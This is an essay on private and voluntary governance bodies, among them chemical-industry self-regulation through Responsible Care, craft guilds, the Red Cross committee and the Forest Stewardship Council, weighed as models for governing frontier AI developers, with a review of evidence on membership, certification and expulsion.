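# Private and voluntary governance bodies as models for managing high-risk technology

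## What private governance bodies are and when they form

A private governance body is an organisation outside the state that sets rules for conduct and tries to get people to follow them. Many trades have one, and most deal with lesser harms such as misleading advertisements or shoddy repairs. A few deal with technology that can kill on a large scale. The companies that run nuclear reactors in the United States inspect one another through an institute they set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical manufacturers have a code of safety and environmental practice called Responsible Care. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, now have such bodies too, and people keep proposing more.

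An association of firms has companies as members and is funded mostly by their dues. Industry self-regulation, in which firms in one industry make rules and apply them to themselves, usually takes place through such an association. A professional body, such as the Royal Institute of British Architects, has individuals as members and can take away a person's standing in the profession. A certifier has clients instead of members. It tests a product, a firm or a person against a standard and issues a certificate. Mascini points out in *What should governments take into account...*, a review of the literature on private regulators, that a certifier can withhold or withdraw a certificate but cannot prosecute anybody, and that it is paid by the firms it inspects. An endowed foundation is funded by its own property and exerts influence by attaching conditions to what it gives away. An informal meeting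 of experts is the loosest form, with no staff or budget, and can hold people only to what they agreed in front of one another.

An assessment of private governance can depend heavily on which type of body it considers. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use under four scenarios, and the weakest is self-regulation by the companies that serve the models. It is the only scenario that blocks any mechanisms outright, and all three it blocks need a trusted outsider to vouch for what a company attests about itself. But the paper defines self-regulation as firms acting without an independent certifier, and acknowledges that accredited laboratories or auditors could raise the ratings. The low score therefore applies to an association acting alone and is weak evidence about one that hires a certifier.

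### How far outside the state

Most of these bodies have some connection to government. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) places them on two scales, independence from government and the legal force of their rules. At the most independent end, a group writes its rules privately. At the other end, a minister or public authority has to approve them, and in between, representatives of the public take part without having the final say. On the scale of legal force, some rules bind in court, and some apply unless a firm can show that it met the same goal another way. Others carry only a social penalty such as ostracism, and the weakest carry no penalty. A rule can gain legal force without any change in how independently it was written, since, as Coglianese (2022) notes, lawmakers can make a voluntary private code binding simply by referring to it in a law.

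For the British government, McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019), in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, reviewed about 100 sources and adopted a ladder of five grades from Bartle and Vass (2005):

| Grade | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Tacit | Little or nothing openly; no statute stands behind the scheme |
| Facilitated | Encourages or endorses the scheme, still without the full force of statute |
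| Devolved | Parliament gives statutory powers to the scheme |
| Delegated | A public authority hands over statutory powers |
| Co-operative | Regulator and industry work together on regulation that rests on statute |

The British Lion mark on eggs is a tacit scheme. Producers vaccinate hens against salmonella and submit to independent audits because shoppers know the mark. About 85% of British eggs come from the scheme. FINRA, the member-funded body that polices US stockbrokers, is near the other end of the range, with a government commission overseeing it. Reports call both "self-regulation", which is one reason studies of whether it works so often disagree.

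A body also does not need a legal mandate to have power. Colin Scott studied private organisations that regulate public ones. Some exercise powers under a statute and others rely on contract, but he found that a third group, with no mandate at all, can still constrain governments considerably.

### What the body does for its members

Why would competitors set up an organisation to tell them what to do? Take ten firms in an industry that the public sees as one thing, so that an accident at any of them costs each of the ten 100 in lost custom and falling share prices. It also costs people outside the industry 5,000. Each firm starts with a 3% chance of an accident and could take two precautions. The first cuts the chance to 1%, the second removes what is left. If each accident counts as a separate loss, the expected savings from one firm's precautions look like this:

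| | Cost to the firm | Saves that firm | Saves the ten together | Saves the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precaution (3% to 1%) | 8 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Second precaution (1% to 0) | 15 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

A firm acting alone will not pay 8 for a precaution that saves it 2. If a body binds all ten firms to take the precaution, each pays 8 and saves 20 (2 from its own precaution and 18 from the others'), so each gains 12 by having the body. The members refuse the second precaution, which costs 15 and saves them 10 in total. They refuse it even though it would spare the public an expected loss of 50, because the body serves its members' shared interest, which does not include all of the public's.

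The shared loss is real enough in chemicals. Andrew King and his colleagues, whose research features in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, found that after each accident the shares of companies with related operations fell too, and that these spillover losses became much smaller once Responsible Care began. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees the same structure in frontier AI, where one developer's Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of all of them. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and his remedy is insurance.)

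If one of the ten firms agrees and then quietly stops paying, it keeps 8 and its own expected loss rises by 2, so it is 6 better off, while the other nine lose 18 between them. This is free riding, or enjoying the benefit of others' precautions without paying for one's own. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances where self-reg is likely to be most effective* (2000) cites evidence from Australia's corporate regulator that a firm can free ride either by staying out of the scheme or by joining and not keeping the rules. The body can still be worthwhile despite free riding. If only five firms comply, each pays 8 and saves 10, which is better than having no body, though the other five save 10 and pay nothing.

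Firms are more tempted to join without complying when outsiders can see which firms are members but not which are careful. The worst performers then have the most to gain from the body's good name, so they tend to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. King's other research suggests that this concern is justified. He found that Responsible Care had neither attracted the more responsible firms nor made its members improve, which would mean that the code reassured investors without making plants safer.

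Capture is control of a body by the people it exists to restrain. An industry has to win over a government agency to capture it, but an association of firms is already in its members' hands. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that with self-regulation, capture "is there from the outset". McEntaggart and colleagues report that when food and alcohol companies write the rules for their own marketing, the rules tend to be weak. Certifiers face a similar problem because they depend on fees from those they judge. Mascini recounts that one certifier scored the Peanut Corporation of America "excellent" for food safety shortly before a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Public inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof.

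This is hard to prevent because most people who understand a technology work in its industry. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects private bodies for AI to draw at least some of their experts from the developers, in which those experts may have a financial stake. He suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the board, and setting a statutory cap on the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

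### The threat of regulation

The state, or the prospect of state action, might get the ten firms to take the second precaution. The threat of regulation is the expectation that government will step in if private rules fail, and it pushes firms to obey those rules. Suppose the firms believe that a law would demand the same result in a clumsier way, costing each firm 25 instead of 15, and that acting first would prevent the law. Taking the precaution voluntarily leaves each firm 5 worse off, while waiting leaves each 15 worse off if the law comes. They should act first only if they think the chance of a law is above one in three.

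Most of the evidence fits this picture, with some exceptions. Ogus cites studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators enforced their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of public intervention. He adds that they may not believe the threat. Pressure from the British government failed to change how pub-owning companies treated their tenants. The government set a deadline for improvement, gave the companies another chance when they missed it, and finally legislated in 2016. Egg producers, as McEntaggart and colleagues point out, acted after officials voiced concern about salmonella without making an explicit threat, but their sales were also falling. The same review describes work by Short and Toffel (2010) on American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act. Plants under heavy government surveillance did more of what they had promised, while explicit threats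 made no visible difference, so surveillance may matter more than threats.

### Six cases from dangerous technology

Most of this comes from ordinary industries. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Jia Yuan Loke looked for cases closer to AI during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He collected 20 leads by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues. He spent an hour or two on each and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led with little help from governments or standards bodies, whether the issue affected third parties, and whether it concerned a technology rather than something like forests or food. The first and last criteria counted double. Seven cases seemed somewhat similar to AI development, but he dropped one, the creation of the US Air Commerce Act, because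 he found too little information about it.

He judged two of the remaining six the most successful: the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign of 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and Asilomar. Five conditions seemed to make such efforts more likely. First, people could see the risk, usually because something had just happened. The effort in nanotechnology, where little had happened, failed. Second, government looked ready to act if nobody else did, though this was not true in Szilard's case. Third, the field was small enough for people to reach one another. In synthetic DNA, for example, four companies held 80% of the market. Fourth, there was help from gatekeepers, which are parties that control something others need, such as a scientific journal or a large customer. Fifth, at least a few eminent scientists backed the effort, even while others of equal standing objected.

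Loke calls his scores "highly subjective" and warns that several of the six cases come from biotechnology. Somebody did try in all six, so the cases offer little evidence about why nobody did on other occasions. He is comparing efforts that went well with efforts that went badly. He had also meant to score how far the parties' interests conflicted, but gave up for lack of information. That criterion could well matter most for companies racing to sell rival products. The five factors are best taken as hypotheses, though the second and third appear often in the wider literature.

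In most of these cases, government later took over the rules. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of research funding. The government version isn't always stricter. After companies that make synthetic DNA agreed on standards, the US health department issued its own document, which Loke was surprised to find weaker than either private standard.

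### When self-regulation works

A governance body can form without being effective. Gunningham and Rees (1997), the usual starting point on effectiveness, argued in *Industry self regulation* that self-regulation can be effective and efficient in at least some settings. They thought economists had overlooked this by studying individuals rather than groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed it too soon. They examined its strengths and weaknesses from five angles, which also serve as a list of conditions to check: whether an institution mediates between the single firm and wider society, whether the industry has a shared morality about how firms should behave, whether firms have built responsibility into their own organisation, whether the institution faces outside pressure, and what part the state and third parties play. Mascini reports that they also distinguished voluntary self-regulation,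 in which government has no part, from two mandated kinds. In full mandated self-regulation, firms design their own systems while government requires and monitors them. In partial mandated self-regulation, firms do only some of the work themselves.

Later reviewers give more concrete conditions. Mascini finds fair agreement that self-regulation does better when firms have experience of it, when the industry is small and its firms alike, when a government backs it, and when the minimum standard is low, though a low standard also achieves less. His other condition is that firms have an obvious interest of their own in preventing harm, which he illustrates with a comparison from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Airlines helped to make flying safer because customers die in crashes, powerful people fly a lot, pilots are well organised and lawsuits are expensive. Shipping companies did far less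 because sailors were badly organised, passengers were powerless and insurers absorbed the losses. In terms of the ten firms, an airline's own loss from an accident is much closer to the public's loss than a shipping company's is. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair argue more generally that the success of self-regulation depends heavily on the gap between private and public interest, and that it is unreliable when used alone.

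Self-regulation seems poorly suited to dangerous technology. An Australian taskforce concluded in a 2000 Treasury report that it works best where there is "no high risk of serious or widespread harm". The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* cites a government handbook that recommends direct regulation for high-risk problems and self-regulation for low-risk ones. The obvious counter-example is the American nuclear operators' institute, which Gunningham and Sinclair rank among the most effective schemes anywhere. But they add that even this institute needed "the regulatory gorilla in the closet", a federal agency that could punish operators who ignored it.

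## Membership: who joins, who stays out and what joining proves

A firm that joins a private governance body takes on costs and gets a share in the body's reputation. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, analyses this exchange with the theory of clubs, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965. A club good is something that a club can keep from non-members and that one member can use without leaving less for the others, such as an uncrowded golf course or the reputation of a respected association. Unlike a golf club, which exists to serve its members, an environmental club exists to get its members to produce something for everybody else, such as cleaner air, and they share in its reputation in return. Dues are usually a small part of the cost of membership, most of which comes from following the rules.

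Joining an association can be more convincing than a firm's own claim to behave well, because outsiders often cannot see how the firm behaves, and it can drop its own policy whenever it likes, whereas an association's rules are harder to change. A name that many firms share also becomes better known. But if every firm joins, membership does not help anyone pick out the careful ones. Members that follow the rules may also get little in return if customers, investors and regulators don't reward them.

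### How high to set the bar

Whether a firm gains by joining depends on the standard and on whether anyone checks that members meet it. Being known as a member helps the dirtiest firms most because, as King and Lenox (2000) argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, poor performers are the most likely targets for environmental groups, lawsuits and inspectors.

| Firm | Worth of the name | Cost if nobody checks | Cost of a modest standard, checked | Cost of a strict standard, checked |
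|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Dirty | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 |

If nobody checks compliance, all three firms join and none of them changes anything. The dirty firm gains 9 and the clean one only 3, which is an example of adverse selection. With a modest standard and real checks, all three still gain slightly from joining, but they have to meet the standard. With a strict standard, only the clean firm joins, and the dirty one carries on outside as before. A stricter body's reputation should be worth more to its members, which would bring some firms back, but in this example it would have to be worth twice as much before the dirty firm had any reason to join.

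*Government Clubs*, a study of voluntary programmes that government agencies run, found the same trade-off. The programmes that offered the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, because agencies attached demanding entry conditions to large rewards. Some bodies ease this trade-off by offering grades. LEED, which certifies buildings, has four grades, from Certified to Platinum, so applicants can aim for the one they can afford.

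The harm from most pollution depends on the total emitted, so a voluntary body can reduce it even if the worst firm does not join. Where one accident can kill thousands, the worst firm may account for most of the danger, so gaps in membership matter more. Some reactor start-ups have not joined the American nuclear operators' institute, and only some frontier AI developers belong to their association, the Frontier Model Forum.

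### Responsible Care in the 1990s

The best evidence on membership comes from Responsible Care, a code the American chemical industry adopted after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Investors seem to have grouped companies together too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the losses an accident at one company caused for others grew after a major crisis in the industry, then shrank under the new code.

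In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short.

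This is close to the unchecked body in the table, so club theory predicts that dirty firms will join and stay dirty. Some sociologists instead expected members to improve without formal penalties, as chief executives shamed one another in private meetings, new values spread, and backward firms picked up good techniques from advanced ones.

To test the two predictions, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry,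 and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms in more polluting branches of the industry were also more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch. Membership, taken alone, was therefore a sign that a company's plants were somewhat worse than average.

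A later working paper, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003), sorts the industry into four groups. Leaders such as Dow and DuPont joined and did the work, because their own reputations made up so much of the industry's. Laggards joined, probably for legal protection, and did little. Free riders, mostly small firms or firms with little chemical business, stayed out, as perhaps did a few "loners" that cleaned up but did not want to be associated with the laggards. If many clean firms stayed out for that reason, the membership would get steadily worse. King and Lenox looked for this and found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join.

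Members also improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year, a small gap that adds up. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that removed fixed differences between firms, so the estimated effect depended only on firms that joined or left during the period. The estimate was still unfavourable to members but no longer statistically significant. Few firms changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

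After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest the code may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully report large reductions that had nothing to do with membership.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

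Firms decide whether to join, and whatever makes them join may also affect their record. If firms with old plants that are hard to clean up join to learn from the others, members will improve slowly even if the code helps them. If firms join for the publicity after already deciding to clean up, their quick improvement may owe nothing to the code. This self-selection can bias a comparison of members with non-members in either direction, and nobody can tell which without knowing why firms joined.

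Economists try to get around this problem with an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't affect the result in any other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in a draft called *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make joining Responsible Care more attractive to Dow as a company. If Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would enter the programme too, although nothing about Louisiana had changed. If plants that enter this way then pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

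The published study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For firms with several plants, the instruments were the characteristics of the firm's other plants. For the full sample, they were participation rates across the industry and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

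The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. If Dow's engineers carried a technique from New Jersey to Louisiana, the instrument would affect the result in a second way. Still, neither this study nor King and Lenox's, which uses a different method, finds any benefit. It is less clear why membership would make pollution worse. King and Lenox's explanation is that membership works like insurance, reducing pressure from critics, so firms make less effort.

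### Accidents may be different

Responsible Care looks better on accidents, which matter more than routine emissions for dangerous technology. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their instrument for membership was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that came from pollutants it already had to control by law. Firms with a higher share were more likely to join because they could meet the code's pollution rules at little extra cost, but the authors argue that the share did not directly affect plant safety.

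In the raw figures, however, members had a higher accident rate than non-members. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, their slides on the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year among members and 1.12 among non-members. Their model still finds a large benefit because it estimates that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the code, almost four times the non-members' rate.

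Members did run larger and more hazardous operations, so some correction in this direction makes sense, but this one is shaky. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers accept. The model also produces impossible estimates. Without Responsible Care, the estimated rate of accidents involving process failures or breaches of safety rules related to the code is 6.70 per 100 plants, but the rate for the broader class that includes them is only 4.31.

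Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares members' plants with outside plants that resemble them on paper. They found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' actual rate of 1.59, that would be a fall of about 30%, which they value at $180 million a year in avoided losses. The smaller figure seems safer to use, though matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

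Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the same code could reduce accidents but not pollution, because preventing accidents and cutting emissions have different costs and rewards. Cutting emissions often means rebuilding part of a plant, and the firm may get nothing back if no law restricts the pollutant. Preventing accidents depends more on senior managers' attention, and it saves the firm money on insurance and liability. Responsible Care made chief executives sign an annual report and explain themselves to their peers at regional meetings, which could be enough to get their attention. In the earlier example of ten firms, accident prevention would be like the first precaution, which members will take once a body coordinates them, and cutting emissions would be like the second, which they refuse.

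### What certification changed

King and Lenox had suggested that penalties from "informed outsiders" might be what the programme lacked. In 2002 the programme's vice-president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the programme was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. In the article, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Yosie said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform.

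Laws and regulations also covered a growing share of Responsible Care's activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to an estimate cited in a 2013 draft on third-party certification by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Members therefore needed a new way to set themselves apart. Compulsory certification began in 2005, and every member had to be audited by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited outside firms audit both headquarters and plants.

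The published version of that paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, which removes the influence of anything that affected the whole industry. It also uses instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

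Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on how likely or severe they were. This is weaker evidence than the result for emissions, because serious accidents are rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on only 304 in almost 24,000 plant-years, and a study with so few can easily miss a moderate improvement.

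Certification may have achieved so little partly because auditors certify a management system. A company has to show that it sets goals and reviews its progress, but it does not have to meet any particular level of emissions. Yet Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also specifies no emission levels, and ISO 14001 has a better record. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined the standard's effect on legal compliance at about 3,700 American facilities, and Prakash and Potoski conclude in a book that its members on average pollute less and comply better. However, the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues mentions work by King and others that found no link between ISO 14001 and lower emissions.

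If the favourable findings are right, the difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care may come from which firms were already members when audits began. A firm that doubts it can pass an audit will probably not apply for ISO 14001, but Responsible Care let such firms join freely for 15 years before it introduced audits.

The industry's own current figures do not establish whether membership reduces emissions. The American Chemistry Council reports that Responsible Care facilities among its members cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% between 2017 and 2023, or about 1% a year. But there is no comparable figure for non-members, and in the 1990s emissions fell steeply across the industry with no detectable contribution from membership. The association also warns that it does not verify the data, and that changes in collection may make the 2020 figures hard to compare with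 earlier ones.

### Repairing membership

How much an audit proves depends largely on what the auditor examines. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes a voluntary check that Responsible Care offered before its reform. The check established whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. A group of chemical manufacturers found checks of this kind inadequate when choosing distributors for their most hazardous products, so they negotiated a second kind of inspection, in which an inspector reports how workers at the distributor's site actually unload the trucks.

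Publishing the results would let outsiders reward good members and avoid bad ones, but associations have been reluctant to do it. In 2000 the American Chemistry Council decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance, but planned to show the ranking only to members. When Nash wrote, no American trade association required members to disclose the results of their verifications, and the audited company usually owned the report. Researchers could assess Responsible Care only because a federal law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member.

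Expulsion is the remedy for adverse selection with the most direct evidence, though there isn't much. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox writes that dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms another, and that the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. He gives no effect size and calls the link to expulsion speculation. With only four programmes, any other difference between the industries could explain the pattern. For instance, the textile code was optional for the association's members, and Nash reports that the firms taking part tended to supply clothing brands that had their own codes.

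The chemical distributors' association suspended several companies that missed a self-assessment deadline in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three that refused to have an outside laboratory review their environmental policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Companies that did badly in an audit kept their membership and had a year to correct the problems and pay for another audit. That seems a sensible division, since a firm can admit to a weakness without losing its membership but cannot stay if it refuses inspection. However, the association did not publish the names of the companies it expelled, so customers could not easily learn of an expulsion.

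In the United States, expulsion is also usually the worst penalty an association can impose, because competition law restricts how competitors may punish one another. An association cannot remove this limit by itself, and a firm that expects to be expelled can resign first. Some members of the American Chemistry Council reportedly resigned when it pressed them to improve. The association's reputation then becomes more accurate, but the plant that caused concern keeps operating without oversight from its peers.

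A governance body can get firms to accept strict rules by making membership a condition of something they cannot easily do without. Chemical distributors accepted strict rules because they depended on the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to inspect their distributors, but each manufacturer did it differently, and the distributors preferred one common audit to many separate ones. A distributor that refused all inspections risked losing its supplies. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", meaning that large firms with a reputation to protect set rules for the firms they trade with. She thinks codes may be most effective in this form, although nobody had yet measured whether the distributors' code reduced harm.

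Insurers and large buyers that insist on membership put similar pressure on firms, and this pressure can cross borders. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* traces how Responsible Care spread among 195 countries between 1985 and 2017. A national industry association was more likely to join if its country exported chemicals to countries whose associations already belonged. The total volume of a country's chemical trade made no difference.

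## Ranks, offices and votes inside the body

Expulsion is a blunt penalty, because a firm that has left an association is no longer watched by its peers. Ranks allow a milder penalty, since a member can lose rank and stay in the body. They also show outsiders how skilled a member is, reward service that the body could not afford to pay for, and settle who may judge whom. An AI developer might value being named a "Frontier Lab" for the same reasons.

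Suppose a member gains 5 by skipping a safety check, and the body catches one offender in ten. The penalty must then exceed 50 to deter the member. Expulsion won't deter a newcomer whose membership is worth 20, but it will deter a member who has spent years reaching a rank worth 80. The body can also demote the senior member instead of expelling it, and so continue to monitor it. But senior members, because they have the most to lose, also have the most reason to hide a mistake.

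Evidence that ranks themselves reduce accidents is hard to find. The older and larger bodies that use ranks and elections offer more evidence of how these arrangements go wrong.

### Craft guilds

Most European guilds brought together people in one occupation. A boy joined as an apprentice and lived in a master's household for a fixed term, which in London was usually at least seven years. He then became a journeyman, who worked for wages and often moved from town to town. To become a master, he had to pay a fee and, in many trades, make a masterpiece for the existing masters to judge. Only masters could open a workshop and take apprentices. Masters also usually chose the guild's officers, who could search workshops, fine members and, in serious cases, expel them.

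Historians disagree about whom this ladder served. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds arose to provide transferable skills. An apprentice costs his master money at first, in food and spoiled material, and repays it only once he is useful. If he costs 10 in the early years and then brings in 5 a year, the master needs two good years to break even, and loses money if the apprentice leaves for a rival's wages before then. A guild could prevent this by barring anyone who had not finished his term from working in the trade. Epstein also thought that guilds spread techniques through travelling journeymen and gave inventors a temporary advantage. *Apprenticeship, Flexibility, and Rigidity* supports part of this account. It reviews recent work on guilds and treats the supposed conflict between craft and innovation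 as probably a nineteenth-century invention.

In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) sees a bargain between guild members and rulers at everybody else's expense. Rulers granted a guild the exclusive right to a trade, members charged more than they could have under open competition, and the guild gave rulers some of the profit in return for enforcement. In her later book, she accepts that the public sometimes benefited but concludes that "guilds tended to do what was best for guild members" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Medieval Guilds*, 2019).

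Epstein and Ogilvie disagree partly about what the guilds' survival proves. Epstein thought guilds prospered for over 500 years because they were useful. Ogilvie replies that an institution can last for centuries because it serves powerful people, whether or not it is efficient. She seems right on this point, since a guild with a legal monopoly did not have to compete with anything better.

Epstein's account also depends on guilds having kept apprentices with their masters. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, accepts that apprentices and masters had reasons to cheat each other, but finds little evidence that guilds prevented this and little reason to expect that guilds could. Apprenticeship may therefore have passed on skills without much help from guilds.

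The rules on who could become a master also support Ogilvie's view. Many guilds charged masters' sons less or excused them from some requirements, and many excluded Jews, people of illegitimate birth and most women other than masters' widows. A son who had grown up in the workshop might need less training, but the other rules had nothing to do with skill. *A review essay on The European Guilds* similarly concludes that guilds mainly benefited their members and used regulation to exclude outsiders.

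The examination was the guilds' weak point, because the masters who judged a masterpiece would soon be competing with its maker and so gained by failing good candidates. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a guild was keeping standards high or keeping competitors out. Revolutionary France abolished its guilds in 1791. A modern body that certifies engineers or auditors has the same problem unless it finds examiners who do not compete with the candidates.

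### The Knights Hospitaller

The Order of Malta, formerly the Knights Hospitaller, is a Catholic order that began by running a hospital for pilgrims in Jerusalem. It has had ranks for most of its nine centuries, and it provides evidence about organisation but not about technology.

When the order ruled Malta, from 1530 to 1798, a man normally had to prove noble descent to become a knight of the highest class. After serving on naval expeditions and living at headquarters for some years, he could claim an estate, largely by seniority, and keep part of its income. This was a cheap way to reward dangerous service, and it gave older knights a lot to lose. But seniority was a poor test of ability, because a knight could gain it just by remaining in the order long enough.

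The knights elected a Grand Master for life, through several rounds of electors, and had no settled way to remove him. In 1581 the order's council suspended Jean de la Cassière, confined him and put a rival in charge. The pope summoned both men to Rome and restored la Cassière, who died there before he could return.

Today the order has three classes. Members of the first take religious vows, members of the second promise obedience, and members of the third, by far the largest, do neither. Until 2022 the Grand Master had to come from the first class and have noble ancestry, which left a few dozen candidates at most in an order of about 13,500. In December 2016 the Grand Master, Matthew Festing, dismissed a senior minister in a dispute over a charity programme that had distributed condoms. Pope Francis asked Festing to resign the next month, and the minister got his post back. In 2022 Francis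 imposed a new constitution, under which a Grand Master serves ten years, renewable once, and needs no noble ancestry.

In 1581 and again in 2017, only the pope could settle who was in charge of the Order of Malta. Most private bodies have no comparable authority above them, so such disputes end up in court.

### The Red Cross committee

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war and promotes the laws of armed conflict, began as a group of five men who met in Geneva in 1863. The group chose its own successors, and its governing assembly still elects its own members, so no government, donor or national Red Cross society can vote a member in or out. Under the committee's 1998 statutes, the assembly has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens. Their colleagues vote on whether to re-elect them every four years, and after three terms they need a three-quarters majority.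 The assembly also appoints the directors who run operations.

This protects the trust that the committee needs from both sides in a war. Each side has to let the committee's delegates into its prison camps, and neither would if the other could put its own people in charge of the committee. An assembly elected by governments would struggle to keep that trust.

People who choose their own colleagues may choose people like themselves. For its first sixty years, the International Committee of the Red Cross drew its members from Geneva, mostly from a few well-connected Protestant families. When the committee met on 14 October 1942 to consider a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, it already had reports of the mass deportation and killing of Jews. Many members had favoured the appeal. Philipp Etter, a committee member and that year's president of Switzerland, spoke against it, and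 the committee dropped it. The organisation has since called its record on the Holocaust a failure.

A committee with members from many countries might also have kept silent, for fear of losing access to the camps. But its members would not have included the head of an anxious neutral government, or so many people who shared that government's worries.

### Three chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

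The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, sets standards for well-managed forests, and independent certifiers check forests against them. Its members are not ranked. Each member joins one of three chambers: economic for timber companies and other businesses, environmental for conservation groups, or social for trade unions, indigenous peoples' organisations and similar groups. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

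If 500 businesses and 100 social organisations join, the business and social chambers still have equal weight, so each social member's vote counts five times as much as a business's. Companies therefore cannot take over by signing up more companies. Members also elect the board, which has four directors from each chamber, and can replace directors when their terms end. A motion at the general assembly needs a majority in every chamber, so companies cannot outvote conservationists, but any chamber can block a motion that the other two support.

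That makes change slow. The council's original rules barred certification for most plantations on land where a company had cleared natural forest after November 1994. Some members thought this was unfair to countries that had cleared their forests later and pointed out that it gave companies no reason to repair old damage. Members passed a motion on the problem in 2017 but took until 2022 to agree on a new cut-off date of the end of 2020. Five years may be tolerable for forests, but it would be a long time for a body whose rules concern AI models that developers replace every few months.

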